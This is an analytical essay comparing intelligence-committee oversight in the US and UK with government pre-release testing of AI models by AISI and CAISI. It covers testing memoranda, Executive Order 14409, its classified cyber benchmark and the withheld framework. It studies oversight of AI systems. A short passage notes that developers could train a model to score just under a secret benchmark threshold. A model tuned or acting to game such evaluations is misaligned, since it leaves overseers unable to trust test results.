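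Supporters also say that briefed members have ways to object. They can go directly to the president. Peter Hoekstra, a senior Republican on the House committee, said he had done this at least once and got a policy changed. They can also use Congress's control of spending. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a contingency reserve that Congress has already funded, but the reserve needs new money each year, and Congress can refuse to provide it.

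Eight members can't cut a programme's funds by themselves, which weakens the spending argument. They have to persuade colleagues, who may have only a general description of the programme, so their power over its funding depends partly on how willing they are to share what they learned.

The argument about leaks is stronger, but it depends on how many people in the executive branch already know the secret. Briefing thirty legislators more than doubles a group of twenty but adds little to a group of two thousand. The 1991 conference report addressed this by calling on the executive branch to restrict knowledge within its own ranks just as tightly. The Congressional Research Service could not establish whether presidents had followed that guidance, or whether they had generally reserved the Gang of Eight procedure for the most sensitive covert actions.

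### What the ISC may demand

Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 limited the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) to examining the spending, administration and policy of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The prime minister appointed the committee's members and received its reports. The head of an agency could withhold information from the committee if they judged it too sensitive to hand over.

The Justice and Security Act 2013 took the power to withhold information away from agency heads, who must now provide what the ISC requests unless a secretary of state decides otherwise. The minister may withhold sensitive information in the interests of national security, or any information they would think it proper to refuse an ordinary House of Commons select committee. The second ground gives ministers considerable discretion because it extends beyond national security.

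The ISC at least learns when a minister has refused a request, and on whose authority. An American committee may not know that an agency has applied the clause on sources and methods. But American agencies have a general duty to volunteer information, while the 2013 act obliges the British agencies to respond to requests.

The 2013 act also allowed the ISC to examine operations, but normally only if the committee and the prime minister are both satisfied that the operation is over and that the matter is of significant national interest. The committee can examine other operations if the prime minister asks it to or an agency volunteers the information. It may take evidence from outside witnesses, but it can't show them classified material to get a second opinion.

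Either House of Parliament can reject the prime minister's nominees to the ISC, but neither can appoint anyone else. Members choose their own chair. There was no committee between 30 May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for an election, and 16 December, when a new one was in place.

The prime minister must consult the committee before removing damaging material from one of its reports, and the published report must state that material has been removed.

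In 2026 the government also consulted the ISC about redactions to government papers, after the Commons demanded documents about Lord Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington. Catherine Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, wrote in November that officials would check a further batch for passages that might harm national security or international relations, and would refer any redactions on those grounds to the committee. But the prime minister still makes the final decision on the committee's own reports.

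### Who employs the ISC's staff

The staff of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) work for the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, although the committee oversees substantial parts of that department. The committee objected that an overseer should not be part of, or "beholden to", a body it supervises (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). In May 2025 its chairman, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards on the committee's independence, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*.

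The committee's figures show how much power the department had over it. After the 2013 act, the ISC's office had an agreed size of 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's December *Press Notice* (2025), the Cabinet Office cut this to 9 posts and £1.425 million for 2024/25. Annual spending by the organisations the ISC oversees had risen by £3 billion since 2014. The committee said that problems with its resources, governance and remit had at times left it "unable to perform its statutory functions". The contact address for its press officer was also a Cabinet Office email account.

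The ISC's remit also depends on the government. A memorandum of understanding with the prime minister lists the organisations that the committee oversees beyond the three agencies, and for four years the committee had complained that ministers would not update the memorandum. Other departments had set up new teams to work on intelligence and security, and the select committees responsible for those departments weren't equipped to scrutinise secret work fully.

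The committee publicly attacked the Cabinet Office while depending on it for staff and money, which suggests that dependence does not always make an overseer deferential. However, the attack concerned the committee's own resources, so it is little guide to how hard the committee questions MI5. The shortage of staff could also weaken scrutiny even if no member wanted to please the agencies.

Some concessions followed the public complaints. In July 2025 the committee met the prime minister for the first time in more than ten years, and by December it had approval to recruit. It had earlier asked for 15 temporary posts on top of the original 15.1. A deputy prime minister agreed to them before the 2024 election, but officials did not act on his decision before Parliament dissolved.

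In the Commons in February 2026, Julian Lewis, a former chairman of the ISC, asked the government to make the committee independent of the Cabinet Office. The minister, Darren Jones, replied that the government had increased the staffing budget and was still considering whether someone other than the Cabinet Office should employ the committee's staff (Lewis, 2026, *Cabinet Office*).

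## What is known of the terms on which governments test AI models

Most of the terms on which AISI and CAISI test unreleased models are in unpublished agreements with developers, whereas the statutes that set out what the intelligence committees may see are public. Britain has released three memoranda with developers, but they contain very little about testing. The American public record consists of announcements and an executive order, and the White House has kept the framework made under that order secret.

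### Bletchley and the first American agreements

The voluntary arrangements took shape at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. According to a UK government press release (2023), they recognised that governments and companies both had a role in testing new models before and after deployment. Governments would ensure that external testing took place, share results with other countries "where relevant" and work towards common standards "in due course". This language does not specify which models developers should hand over or when.

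CAISI signed its memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to "major new models" before and after public release. The office also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. NIST didn't say which models counted as major, how long before release access would start, or what the two governments could tell each other.

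Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, said the memoranda were not legally binding. That is usual for such documents, but NIST's announcement didn't mention their legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The report quotes NIST's announcement rather than the memoranda, so it may mean only that NIST announced no such provision.

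### Britain's memoranda with developers

The British government signed memoranda with three developers in 2025 and published all three. The memoranda deal mainly with investment, science and public services, and each has only a sentence or two about AISI.

In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and AISI's parent department say they will continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says only that cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI and starting a programme to share technical information.

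The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) goes furthest. It gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and runs for 36 months, but it doesn't define "priority" or specify whether access starts before release, which versions AISI gets or how long a test may last.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They do not affect any binding agreements between the parties, so separate testing contracts could exist, but none of the three identifies one.

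The memoranda give ministers other reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. Google DeepMind may lend engineers to government departments and will try to build a version of its Gemini model around England's national curriculum. OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for data centres. The minister responsible for AISI therefore wants investment and services from companies that AISI tests. The Google DeepMind memorandum partly addresses this problem by providing that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government contracts, but it contains no similar assurance about AISI's findings.

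Developers have published some of what is known about AISI's access. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, said that AISI had helped test the company's most capable models since November 2023. Under a new memorandum, the company would share proprietary data and ideas with AISI and publish some research jointly with it. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* introduces similar accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI and calls both collaborations voluntary.

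Ministers have disclosed less. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the kind of pre-release access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, began his answer by saying that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. When the prime minister removes material from a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the report must state that something is missing. Parliament receives no comparable notice that AISI has tested a model, or that a developer did not offer one.

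### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two agreements from 2024. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that a spokesperson confirmed the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

CAISI described the agreements in general terms. They cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. CAISI didn't say whether the agreements entitle it to models with reduced safeguards or whether developers decide each time. It also didn't break down its total of more than 40 evaluations by company, and the total may include tests of models already on sale, so it is a poor measure of how much access CAISI gets before release.

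The renegotiation suggests that developers don't set the terms alone. CAISI said that the new versions reflected directives from the secretary of commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's announcements in 2024 were mostly about safety risks and ways to reduce them, whereas CAISI's in 2026 stressed national security and international competition in AI. A change of government had evidently altered the purpose of the testing. Outsiders can't tell whether it also altered what testers may see or publish, because they have neither the old memoranda nor the new ones.

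Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its own page about the agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. It may have been routine maintenance, and NIST's version of the announcement remained available.

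### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is the most detailed public text on American testing. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives three departments 60 days to design a system: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They must consult the director of NIST, among others, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

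The process in the text runs roughly as follows:

1. The departments develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development reaches that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
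4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, who may receive it well before the public does. The government could therefore see a model more than 30 days before anyone can buy it, although the order doesn't provide for further access once the partners have it. Press reports often described the 30 days as ending at public release.

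Besides confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, the order calls for limits on use and protections for cybersecurity and intellectual property. It also calls for protections against insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model. It leaves the content of all of these to the framework. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't sue under it if officials ignored these protections. Other laws might still protect the developer's trade secrets.

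The order contains a clause against mandatory licensing but leaves the departments' existing legal powers intact. These include the powers the Commerce Department used that same month to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

A developer that declines to take part can still receive the designation. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that the NSA assesses models whether or not their developers want it to, and that officials may keep the results from them. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that companies would face a "benchmark you can't see or contest". But the NSA would probably struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help, so a company that declined could at least delay its designation until release.

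The Congressional Research Service saw other possible gaps. Major developers might refuse to join, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that companies that joined might face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results. The answers would help testers, since AISI's researchers currently don't learn how the top models are trained.

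### How voluntary the American system is

By the summer of 2026, developers had reasons to cooperate that were not in any of the agreements. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic on the security of its two blocked models before letting them return to the market. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. OpenAI and Google may have been willing to cooperate anyway, but they had just seen the government block a competitor's models.

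Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, doubts that the system is voluntary. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This overstates the order, which gives officials no such power, but it is a fairer description of what the export controls did to Anthropic.

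American testers depend less on developers if developers believe that shutting out the government may bring export controls on their next models. A testing office then has less reason to fear exclusion and can be harsher. But CAISI doesn't decide whether to impose controls, even though it is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff can rely on that threat only if their superiors are willing to use it on their behalf. AISI has no similar threat behind it, and developers withheld models from it in 2026, as a later section describes.

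### The framework that nobody published

The order's deadline for the framework was 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the government had met it. On 4 August officials went through the framework in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document, and that it was unclear whether the version they discussed was final.

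What the public knows of its contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account:

- It covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition.
- During the review, the government stores the models in high-security environments, limits which employees can use them and logs who does.
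- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single office runs the review.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. Test results would then be more relevant to what customers will get. But a serious flaw found at that stage takes a lot of work to fix, and the developer has a launch date to meet. These accounts don't settle whether a developer must also supply a helpful-only version, and nobody has published the document that would.

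On 7 August, Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework and for records on the programme's participants, terms of participation and legal authority. It sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the secret review.

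The government refused on 30 October. It did so despite an agreement reached with the group in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The refusal came with an index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised it:

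| Records withheld | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

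The framework's date supports the official's claim that the government met its deadline. The correspondence shows that officials had started clearing trusted partners about five weeks earlier, so part of the system was running before its rules were complete. The partners' names came from customer lists that the companies had submitted in confidence. Early users thus seem to be chosen from a developer's own customers, though the index doesn't show who proposed or rejected any name.

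### The clauses that would show a tester's dependence

Several clauses in a testing agreement would help show whether a testing office is free to do its job. Nondisclosure terms limit what it may reveal. A developer's right to review drafts could be harmless if it covers only factual errors and trade secrets, but not if the developer can also delete conclusions. The agreement may also allow or forbid testers to show results to outside experts. If the developer can end the agreement at short notice, testers have more reason to worry about how it will react to a harsh report.

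| Agreement | What is public | Nondisclosure terms | Developer's review of drafts | Consulting outsiders | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic (2024, since renegotiated) | Announcements | Not announced | Not announced | Work with the UK institute announced; nothing on private experts | Not announced |
| CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (2026) | Announcement | Not announced | Not announced | Other government evaluators may take part; nothing on private experts | Not announced |
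| UK memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI (2025) | Full texts | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| UK memorandum with Google DeepMind (2025) | Full text | No clause | No clause | No clause | Runs 36 months; no clause on ending it early |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Full text | Required, but not spelled out | No provision | Officials may share assessments with researchers "as appropriate" | No provision; taking part is voluntary |
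| Framework under the order (2026) | Title, date and length | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

The British memoranda contain no nondisclosure terms, but AISI's testers may still work under such terms in a contract that the government hasn't published. The announcements don't establish whether a developer can veto CAISI's reports.

This makes it harder to recognise deference. If CAISI finds a serious weakness and publishes nothing about it, its staff may have wanted to spare the developer, a contract may have forbidden them to publish, or their own government may have given them an instruction like the one the White House gave CAISI in June 2026. Only the first would be deference by the testers. A reader who had the agreement could at least check the second.

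When officials stopped members of the intelligence committees from taking notes, the members could look up the National Security Act and see that it contained no such ban. But a member of Congress who suspects that a developer has too much control over CAISI's tests has no public text to consult. The European Union has set out its regulator's powers over AI developers in published law, and a later section examines these powers.

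### The reasons given for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to want protection. An unreleased model is valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services, so a government office that holds several, with notes on their weaknesses, is an attractive target. The Congressional Research Service raised the same concern about collecting sensitive model details in federal systems. If testers described a way around a model's safeguards before the developer fixed the flaw, criminals could use it.

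Developers also worry about requests like Protect Democracy's, since outsiders may be able to ask for documents that a company gives to a federal agency. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* calls the order's protections critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public disclosure requests. The case for trust described earlier applies here, and it is fairly strong for the contents of a model.

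Officials defended the secrecy of the American framework on national security grounds and because the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to cheat, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to score just under the threshold while leaving its real abilities almost intact.

Neither reason fully explains why the rules themselves must stay secret. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted in the same article that the government might have to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Intelligence law supports his distinction. The statute on reporting covert action is public and specifies who must receive notice, when and in what form, while the operations it covers stay secret. The government could probably publish testing agreements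 in the same way and keep technical details about each model in a confidential annex.

A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, said that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. This was only a claim that the government could choose what to release. In its October letter, the government went further and argued that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security", although it had already gone through the framework with a group of companies. Sharing a document with firms that have agreed to protect it isn't the same as publishing it, but most of the people the review is meant to protect still don't know the rules that the companies under review have seen.

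Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that filed a separate request, told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved do not have executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain communications confidential. The government has since cited protection for presidential communications as one of its grounds for the refusal. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of those grounds.

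## Briefings without staff or experts

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration began two secret programmes and told very few members of Congress about them. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted calls and messages between people in the United States and people abroad without the warrants that a 1978 surveillance law normally requires. The CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", including waterboarding, which simulates drowning. Two Democrats who attended briefings, Senator Jay Rockefeller and Representative Jane Harman, wrote to officials at the time about what they had heard. Their letters are better evidence than most of what members and officials said later, when both programmes had become public scandals and those involved had reputations to protect.

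The restrictions were tighter for surveillance than for interrogation. Officials told the few senators who heard about the surveillance not to discuss it with anyone else. The CIA's *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009), a list that the agency compiled for Congress, shows at least one committee aide at each of the first ten interrogation briefings, from September 2002 to March 2005. But in the *Additional Views* he attached to a 2014 Senate study of the interrogation programme, Rockefeller recalled that officials at times forbade him to consult his counsel or other staff afterwards.

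### Rockefeller's letter to Cheney

Rockefeller had become vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee (SSCI) earlier in 2003. On 17 July officials briefed him on the surveillance programme, and he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day, as Media Matters (2006) noted. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he wrote by hand because the subject was too secret for his staff or his office computer.

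Rockefeller told Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he couldn't consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate much less endorse these activities". Even without help, he thought the programme sounded like the data mining that the Senate was then voting to stop funding, as the blog emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010) points out. But he needed someone who understood how the NSA selected and filtered messages to tell him whether the two were alike, and a lawyer to tell him whether a president could override the 1978 law.

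The journalist James Risen writes in his book *State of War* that he found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, in a passage reproduced by the digital-rights group EFF. Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. He took it out in December 2005, after the press had revealed the programme and the president had acknowledged it, according to NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*.

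### Harman's letter to the CIA

Harman had been the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee for only a few weeks when the CIA briefed her and the chairman, Porter Goss, on 5 February 2003. The agency's general counsel, Scott Muller, assured them that government lawyers had reviewed the interrogation methods at length and found them lawful. He also told them that the CIA had a videotape of a detainee, Abu Zubaydah, being interrogated, and would destroy it after the agency's inspector general finished an inquiry.

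Harman wrote to Muller five days later, in a letter her office published in 2008. She asked what policy review had taken place, whether the most senior White House officials considered the practices consistent with American principles, and whether the president had approved them. She also urged the CIA to keep the tape, because it would be "the best proof that the written record is accurate" if anyone later questioned that record.

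Harman could judge more of this alone than Rockefeller could, because she did not need a specialist to tell her that destroying a tape destroys evidence. But she could not assess the legal basis herself, since she had only Muller's word for what the lawyers had concluded. She kept asking about it in later briefings but never received the Justice Department opinions she requested.

In his two-paragraph reply on 28 February, Muller repeated that the lawyers had found the techniques lawful. He declined to comment on policy, though he thought it "fair to assume" that the executive branch had addressed it. He didn't answer Harman's question about the president or mention the tape. The CIA had discussed with the White House how to respond to her, according to emptywheel's *CIA Met with White House About How to Respond to Jane Harman's Torture Warnings* (2009).

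The CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes on 9 November 2005, the day after the Senate rejected Senator Carl Levin's proposal for an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that the proposal had alarmed CIA officials, who feared that a commission would discover the tapes. An agency lawyer warned colleagues that commissions tend to make very broad demands for documents. The prospect of an inquiry with the power to demand records worried the agency much more than a letter from an overseer had.

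In December 2007, Harman said in *Rep. Harman Calls on Her Letter to CIA to Be Declassified* that the agency had never responded to her letter. The reply that her office released a month later contradicts this, unless she meant that Muller hadn't answered her questions. If she had forgotten the reply, anyone's memory of these briefings may be unreliable, including the officials'.

### What other lawyers noticed

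The Justice Department's experience with the surveillance programme gives some idea of what Rockefeller might have learned from a lawyer. The White House restricted access inside the executive branch too, and until May 2003 it let only one lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, know about the programme. Yoo wrote the opinions that declared it lawful.

Patrick Philbin and then Jack Goldsmith gained access later in 2003 and soon found problems in Yoo's opinions. Yoo had argued that Congress did not intend the 1978 law to restrict surveillance in wartime, but he didn't mention the law's section on wartime surveillance, which allows it without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war. His opinions also didn't accurately describe everything the NSA was doing. By March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, was refusing to recertify parts of the programme,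 and several senior officials nearly resigned.

The section that Yoo left out was in a published statute, so a committee lawyer could have found it the same way if officials had let one read Yoo's opinions.

On 10 March 2004 the White House called the Gang of Eight, the congressional leaders who receive the most restricted briefings, to an emergency meeting about the Justice Department's objections. It invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the leaders heard about the objections from officials who wanted the programme to continue. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders' consensus was to carry on. Rockefeller and two other attendees, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, denied that there was such a consensus.

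### Whether the members objected

Members of Congress had been briefed on the programme 17 times by the time the press revealed it. Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA until 2005, said that no member suggested stopping it at any briefing. Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the SSCI, said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years and called the release of the letter "a bit disingenuous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Rockefeller replied that he had made his concerns known from the first day.

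Cheney later suggested that Rockefeller wrote only to protect himself. The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'* reports that Cheney, like Hayden, claimed the leaders hadn't objected when he briefed them. Rockefeller wrote that he was keeping the copy in the sealed envelope to have a record, which fits Cheney's reading fairly well but fits just as well if Rockefeller thought a record was all he could get.

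Rockefeller also said, in a 2005 statement quoted by the blog Progress Pond, that the administration never gave members an opportunity to approve or disapprove the programme. Since the law didn't require their consent, a member's silence didn't amount to agreement, but officials could still cite the briefings afterwards as if it did. Rockefeller came to see his interrogation briefings as a "box checking exercise" that let the administration claim it had "fully briefed Congress".

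### The CIA's own list

In April 2009 Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, said that the CIA had not told her in September 2002 that it had already waterboarded a prisoner. Members asked for a record of who had been told what, and in May the agency sent them its list of 40 briefings. Pelosi maintained in *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (2009) that she had attended one briefing, on 4 September 2002, about techniques the administration was considering for future use.

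The CIA's entry for that day contradicts her on the timing, because it refers to techniques that interrogators "had employed" on Abu Zubaydah. The CIA had waterboarded him the month before, but the entry doesn't name the techniques, as the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA's methods* noted, so it doesn't show that anyone mentioned waterboarding.

Nobody had kept transcripts. The agency worked from memos written at the time and from notes of people's recollections, according to a covering letter that Roll Call's *Pelosi Aide Reportedly Present at CIA Briefing* (2009) quotes. Within two weeks, members and former staff had found mistakes, several of which appear in NBC News' *More errors in CIA interrogation briefing list*:

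| Entry in the list | Objection | CIA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller, 4 February 2003, with a note that he had a later briefing of his own | His office said he first heard about the programme on 4 September 2003 | The list makes no claim about when, or whether, the later briefing took place |
| Chris Mellon, a Senate aide, 15 July 2004 | He had left the Senate in April | Admitted the error |
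| Porter Goss, as a congressman, 8 March 2005 | He was running the CIA by then | The list matched the underlying records |
| An aide to the House Appropriations Committee, September 2006 | The committee's chairman said the aide wasn't there | Stood by its record |

Bob Graham, a former SSCI chairman, had a similar experience. The CIA told him it had briefed him on four dates in 2002, but his schedule and notes showed no briefing on three of them (Leopold 2009). The list the agency sent to Congress shows him at only one briefing. *The CIA's Comedy of Briefing List Errors*, by emptywheel, counted errors in at least seven entries and noted that the list uses the phrase "enhanced interrogation techniques" from the start, although the CIA did not adopt it until 2004. At least some of the wording must therefore have been written after the meetings it describes. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director,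 left it to the House committee to decide whether the list was accurate.

The list is probably more reliable about how few people the CIA told. It names only eight members of Congress until October 2005, then five more in about three weeks. All five were Republicans, and none sat on an intelligence committee. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the vice president's office had directed the CIA to brief selected Republican senators to influence negotiations over a bill on detainee treatment. Most of the committee responsible for overseeing the CIA still knew nothing. Officials defended restricted briefings as protection against leaks, but evidently relaxed the restrictions when they needed votes.

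The full committees first heard about the programme on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush announced it to the public. JURIST's *Documents reveal CIA briefed lawmakers on enhanced interrogation techniques* (2010) reports that the CIA briefed at least 68 members of Congress between 2001 and 2007, but most of them were probably not briefed until the full committees were.

### Deference, ignorance or no usable remedy

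Much of lawmakers' silence about surveillance came from not understanding it. Senator Rockefeller said in 2003 that he couldn't evaluate the programme, long before he had to explain himself in public. The Justice Department's lawyers show how much difference expert help could make.

The lack of staff and experts explains less of the silence about interrogation. According to the CIA's list, officials showed the committees' leaders slides in September 2003 that named and described the techniques, and members could form a view of simulated drowning without a technical adviser. Still, officials may have described the methods misleadingly. In March 2006 they told SSCI staff that interrogators kept questioning separate from coercion, but the CIA's records show that interrogators combined the two.

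Members who did object had few ways to act on their objections. As vice chairman, Rockefeller tried and failed to start an investigation of the interrogation programme, and in 2005 the CIA refused him more than 100 documents that its inspector general had cited. In February 2006, he proposed investigating the surveillance programme too, which had by then become public. He complained in a statement that day that the chairman had used a procedural manoeuvre to prevent a vote. The obstacle by then was his being in the minority, which can't make a committee investigate, rather than secrecy.

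Harman found a remedy that revealed no secrets when she introduced a bill in October 2005 to protect anyone in American custody from torture and cruel treatment. Other members could have done the same, and sooner, so the claim that members had no remedy doesn't excuse all of them.

Deference is hardest to establish. Roberts may have been deferring to the NSA when he used his powers as chairman to stop an inquiry, but he also called the surveillance programme "valuable" and belonged to the president's party. Either would explain his conduct without any fear of losing access. Nothing in Harman's letter suggests that she feared losing her briefings if she complained. She was polite and asked questions rather than making accusations, but she plainly didn't accept Muller's account as sufficient.

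In 2007 the Democrats took control of Congress and Rockefeller became chairman. He and the new vice chairman, Kit Bond, won senators the right to consult the committee's counsel about interrogation, and two of its staff began reading CIA cables. Their work grew into the Senate study, which runs to about 6,800 pages. Scrutiny clearly increased once staff could help, but the party in charge changed at the same time, so the increase can't all be attributed to the staff.

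A lack of information and a hostile majority probably did more to keep Rockefeller and Harman from acting than any wish to please the agencies. This may not be true of their colleagues, since members who were content to defer had no reason to write letters and would have left historians far fewer records.

### Whether AI testers can ask for help

Rockefeller's main difficulty doesn't apply to AISI and CAISI, whose staff are technicians. But Yoo was a trained lawyer, and his opinions went uncorrected for so long because almost nobody else able to correct them was allowed to read them. Skilled testers can also make mistakes they don't notice, such as building a test that measures the wrong thing or missing a line of attack that a university specialist or another evaluator would have tried.

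Most of the documented permissions let CAISI work with other American and British government testers, although Executive Order 14409 also lets officials share assessments with researchers "as appropriate". The published memoranda and announcements neither permit nor forbid consulting private experts, so outsiders can't tell whether a tester may ask a professor about a puzzling result.

The clearest barrier is the order's classified benchmark, which an academic without a clearance can't inspect for flaws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the whole process to work like a classified intelligence function. The firm also notes that the order doesn't define the "advanced cyber capabilities" that the benchmark measures.

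Officials may also withhold the results from the developer, which knows its model best and might otherwise have checked them. A company has much more reason, though, to dispute a finding that its model is dangerous than to dispute a reassuring one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the order lets the director of the NSA both set the standards and decide which models meet them, with "no outside validation". Nobody with the relevant expertise would then be in a position to catch errors. This is slightly too strong, because three departments share the work on the benchmark, the director must consult other officials, and the NSA has plenty of experts. But all these people work for the same administration, as Yoo and the officials who relied on him did, and the order does not require any of them to get a second opinion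 from outside the administration.

The Federation of American Scientists would give that job to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. But the centres depend on Pentagon contracts, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so they would be freer to contradict a developer than to contradict the NSA.

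## When the overseen can watch the overseer

The staff who wrote the Senate's study of CIA interrogation had time, colleagues to consult and millions of documents, all of which Rockefeller lacked in 2003. But they read the documents in a CIA building, on a CIA computer network. In January 2014, CIA employees searched the part of that network set aside for the committee. Three official accounts of the search disagree. One is a speech by Senator Dianne Feinstein, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. The others come from the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, and from a board that the CIA's director, John Brennan, convened to decide whether to discipline anyone.

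### A reading room run by the CIA

The committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to investigate the interrogation programme. Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, told the Senate that the committee had wanted the CIA to send the documents to the committee's offices, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, instead offered to make them available at a secure site in northern Virginia.

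The committee had some leverage because it had told the CIA it would subpoena unredacted documents with the real names of officers and the locations of secret prisons. The agency wanted to avoid a long court fight, so it agreed to show committee staff the documents on certain conditions. One condition, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015), was that staff write and store all their notes, drafts and reports on the CIA's system.

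The network, known as RDINet, opened in June 2009. Staff could use it only in the building. CIA contractors read each of the 6.2 million pages several times before releasing them. The documents arrived without an index, so the committee's staff asked for a search tool, and the CIA installed one made by Google.

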